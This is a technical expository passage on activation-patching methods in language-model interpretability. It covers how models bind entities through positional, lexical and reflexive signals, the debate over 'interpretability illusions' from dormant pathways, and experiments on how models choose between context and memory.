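Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

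- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name itself. It finds the pair that contains "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to that name.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word, "tea", and follows it to that word in the prompt.

The third mechanism makes more sense for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?", than for the original, where it seems circular because a pointer to the answer is useful only if the model has already found the answer. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the model can't record at "Tim" its link to "tea". At "tea", however, it can store a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and passes it to the last token, where later layers follow it to the name.

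On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms produce the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

### Making the mechanisms disagree

The second prompt rearranges the pairs and asks about someone else: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers patched the whole residual stream at the last token from this prompt into the run on the first one. The inserted vector carries information about Ann, the second pair and "pie", which now lead to different words:

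| Signal that determines the answer | What it picks out in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair containing "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None of the patched signals | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

In an early layer, the last token has not yet received the binding information, and in a late one it already holds the answer, so patching there would copy "pie" into the first run. The researchers therefore patched each model at the last layer before retrieval. In Gemma-2-2B, the last token received the binding information in layers 16 to 18.

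The answer "pie" is still ambiguous, because both the reflexive mechanism and a patch that copies the finished answer would produce it. To separate the two, the researchers changed Ann's item in the second prompt to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. When patched at the chosen layer, the model didn't answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer to an item missing from the first prompt. When patched one layer later, it did, so the model has no general rule against naming items missing from the prompt.

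### How the mix changes with position and list length

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about which object is in which box and one about who played which kind of music on which instrument. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more, including questions about a Python dictionary and about who filled which container with which drink. In nine of the ten tasks, each group binds three items instead of two.

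With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the patched vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups next to the one the positional signal indicated. In the middle of the list, the signal seems to mark a region instead of a single group.

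The other two signals, reflexive and lexical, are sharper. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last. The model used both when the answer was in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the list from 3 to 20 groups. The positional mechanism worked at both ends of the list at every length, but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of text length, the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until all were equally long. The padding changed the mix of mechanisms slightly, but most of the effect still came from the number of groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list,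 apart from the first group.

They then wrote an equation that predicts a score for each group's item after a patch. Write P, L and R for the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to:

score of item i = w_pos × bell(i − P) + w_lex (if i = L) + w_ref (if i = R)

The first term is a bell curve centred on group P, with a width that depends on P. The other two raise the score of one item each, by weights that depend on its place in the list. The researchers fitted the equation to 8,000 answer distributions from Gemma-2-2B on the music task, one for every combination of P, L and R in a list of 20. Each distribution was an average over 150 patches. On combinations held out from the fitting, the similarity between predicted and actual distributions, where 1 is a perfect match, was:

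| Terms in the equation | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional, exact group only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper compares the full equation's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the prevailing view that models retrieve by position alone. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the version that scored 0.44 puts all its probability on one item and does worse than treating every item as equally likely. A blurred positional signal alone averages 0.76. The full equation is still clearly better, and the second and third rows show that the two sharper signals swap roles as the answer moves from first to third in its group.

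### Disagreement compared with damage

Ablating the lexical signal would do little damage at the end of the list, where the positional signal still leads to the right item. It would do more damage in the middle, where the positional signal often leads to a neighbouring item. As with self-repair, the fallback to the positional signal could by itself explain this difference, without any mechanism switching.

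Patching so that the mechanisms predict different answers gives more information because each wrong answer identifies the mechanism that produced it. The patched model is unlikely to answer "ale" unless some mechanism used Ann's name to search the first prompt. Redundant mechanisms mask one another in an ablation experiment because they normally support the same answer, but here they support different ones.

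The model's answer shows only which signal was strongest, though. If the lexical signal added 3 to the correct item's logit and the positional signal added 2, the lexical signal would determine the answer in every conflict, although the positional signal had supplied 40% of the support in the intact run. The averaged logits are more informative than the answers because they show separate peaks for all three signals.

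The change between the ends of the list and the middle is therefore best described as a change in the strengths of several mechanisms working together. The change between asking for the first and the last item in a group comes closer to a mechanism switch, because each signal is nearly irrelevant where the other is important. Leaving out the lexical term lowers the equation's fit by only 0.01 when the answer comes first, and leaving out the reflexive term lowers it by only 0.02 when the answer comes last. Attention runs backward, which is an independent reason to expect this difference in an unaltered model.

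However, later layers can still respond to the patched state. When a patch made the lexical or reflexive signal point to something missing from the first prompt, the model fell back on the positional mechanism. A positional answer after a patch could therefore be a fallback that the unpatched model would not have used.

The signals also affect each other. When the lexical signal pointed to a group near the positional one, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. When it pointed near the reflexive one, the lexical signal became weaker. In an intact run all three point to the same group, so their contributions may differ from those measured when they pointed to different groups. Interaction effects cause the same difficulty in GPT-2 small, where they make the two directions of patching give different results. The researchers also tested cases where the positional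 signal indicated the same item as one of the others, and the model consistently gave that item. This confirms that the signals reinforce each other but doesn't show how much each contributes.

For questions whose answer comes first in its group, the researchers stopped the query word, such as "tea", from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. Accuracy in Gemma-2-2B fell to 6%, so the model had no adequate replacement for the information it normally gets from those tokens. For questions whose answer comes second, they stopped the query word from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90%. They take this as support for their view that the lexical signal can come from the query word alone. As is usual with ablation, this result is harder to interpret than the drop to 6%, because other signals could also have compensated for the loss.

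### Can patching wake a dormant pathway?

Patching an activation might change the answer through a route that the intact model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only part of a vector. They focused on methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it produces the desired answer.

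Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden values and one output:

hidden values: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The network copies its input through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0 in an unaltered run, so it is a dormant pathway.

Now take the run with x = 1, whose hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and patch it from the run with x = −1, whose hidden values are (−1, 0, −1). Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

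patched h = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

h′ is the activation from the other run. For the direction (1, 1, 0), v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference h′ − h is (−2, 0, −2), and its dot product with v is −√2. Multiplying v by that scalar gives a change of (−1, −1, 0), so the patched values are (0, −1, 1) and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

| What is patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
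| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Whole vector | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) flips the output exactly as patching h₃ does, although h₃ keeps its old value. The patch carries the difference in h₁ between the two runs into h₂ and activates it. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the input through the network.

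Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for the signal that indicates which name comes first, which the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched from sentences with the names in the other order. A successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name, which means lowering the logit difference by more than 100%:

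| What is patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that is read later | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching along the direction halved the logit difference, but patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction's effect also depended heavily on a part that the MLP's output matrix discards, like h₁ in the example. In the residual stream, all three patches worked about equally well.

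The researchers expect such misleading directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concede that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel, and that the patch disturbs one of them, but they think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common.

### The reply, and its bearing on unaltered runs

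*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion", mainly because good explanations also fail the test for one. The test removes the part of a direction that nothing reads and checks whether the patch still works. For h₃, the obviously correct direction, the test splits (0, 0, 1) into an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the read part keeps 20% of the effect. In the example above, the output would fall from 1 to 0.6 instead of to −1, so h₃ would fail the test.

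The 20% figure holds only if the read part keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes h₃ pass, because patching along the rescaled vector flips the output completely. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but claim it would make h₃ look even worse. The direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its read part differs from h₃'s only in length. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't pick out the correct direction in this small network, though for a somewhat different reason. The network has only one output, which reads only one direction. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish more directions there.

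They also argue that the example network copies its input in two ways, as in x − x + x, and that neither description is privileged. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden axes makes (1, 1, 0) play the role of h₃. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

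The GPT-2 evidence is also disputed. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that a single component rarely changes the answer alone, but that three components with the same effect would change it together.

Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That reasonably describes what a network could do, and the backup heads are latent structure in a similar sense. But the effect of patching the direction isn't evidence of how an unaltered network gets its answer. In an unaltered run of the example, h₂ is 0 and contributes nothing.

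### Why a whole vector is safer

The patches in *Mixing Mechanisms* avoid this particular problem because they replace the entire vector. All the coordinates come from the same run, so a difference in one can't change another. In the small network, the whole-vector patch leaves h₂ at 0, its value in every real run.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show geometrically why partial patches are riskier. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that mixing coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for almost any shape. They also note that leaving it can be harmless if later layers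 ignore the change, and that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

Patching a whole vector can still create a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. After the patch in *Mixing Mechanisms*, the last token's vector comes from a question about Ann, while the earlier tokens still come from a prompt with a question about Tim. This mismatch could activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

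Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four models to study how often patches succeed through them. They added new units, or extra inputs to existing neurons, with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt reached. The models behaved normally on these prompts, and switching the pathways off after a patch showed whether its success depended on them. DAS searches for any direction that works, so it will readily find a dormant one if it is there. On a task that requires "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", DAS trained with the more visible kinds of planted pathway relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of its successes.

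These pathways were built to be easy to activate, so the percentages don't indicate how common such pathways are in real models. To test unmodified models, Liu and Chen kept later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when the researchers trained DAS on the last token and excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, which is a much more artificial search than copying a whole vector. The check also often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures for the other models are reassuring but not conclusive.

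### Context against memory

A prompt can also create a conflict between two sources of an answer without patching. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims such as "The grass is definitely purple" and then asked for the colour of grass, so that the context supported "purple" while the model's memory supported "green". Other prompts presented the same claim as "an unverified rumor". In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the context on 90% of the prompts that gave the claim high authority and 14% of those that gave it low authority.

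This isn't a mechanism switch by the definition used here, because the answers differ. But when the context contains the true statement that grass is green, the model could take the same answer from either source.

Shih and colleagues used prompts of that second kind, where context and memory agree, to find the direction in the residual stream that best separated high from low authority. They then took pairs of conflicting prompts and exchanged the values along this direction at eight layers. Their measure of success adds the effects of both exchanges:

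gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap

The measure would be 200% if both exchanges worked perfectly. It was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, so the average exchange closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. Random directions gave about zero. Authority information along these directions affects the choice of source, but most of the difference between the prompts remains after an exchange.

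The directions worked much less well on another task. The researchers asked Qwen what various objects are made of and exchanged values between these prompts. Directions learned on the same task closed 57% of the gap, but directions learned on colours closed only 9%. On colour questions, colour directions closed 74% and material directions closed 21%. Inserting values from colour prompts along the material directions closed 68%. The two tasks therefore seem to use comparable levels of authority along different directions. A researcher who tested only the colour directions on the material task could easily mistake the 9% result for evidence that authority hardly affects the choice there.

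Facts about states and countries showed the widest gap between reading a signal and using it to change behaviour. An authority direction learned on one of these topics separated high- from low-authority prompts on the other with an AUC of at least 0.995. Authority changed how often the unaltered model followed the context by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 for states. Yet when the researchers exchanged values along the direction learned on the other topic, the largest effect at any layer was only 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

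This doesn't prove the model ignores the direction, because these experiments altered one layer at a time, whereas the colour experiments altered eight. After a single exchange, later layers could reread the wording of the claim and restore the original signal, which would be a form of self-repair. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges might have had more effect.

Another comparison from the same experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it leaves the network intact and so gives other components no damage to repair. The researchers added redundant statements to the prompts, such as instructions to repeat each candidate answer unchanged. The effect of authority on the model's choice fell from 45 points to 12 for countries and from 49 to 7 for states, while the imported direction still separated high from low authority about as well as before. Irrelevant padding caused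 a similar fall. The authority signal therefore remained readable even when it had much less effect on behaviour. Later layers may have used the signal less, or a different signal may have outweighed it.
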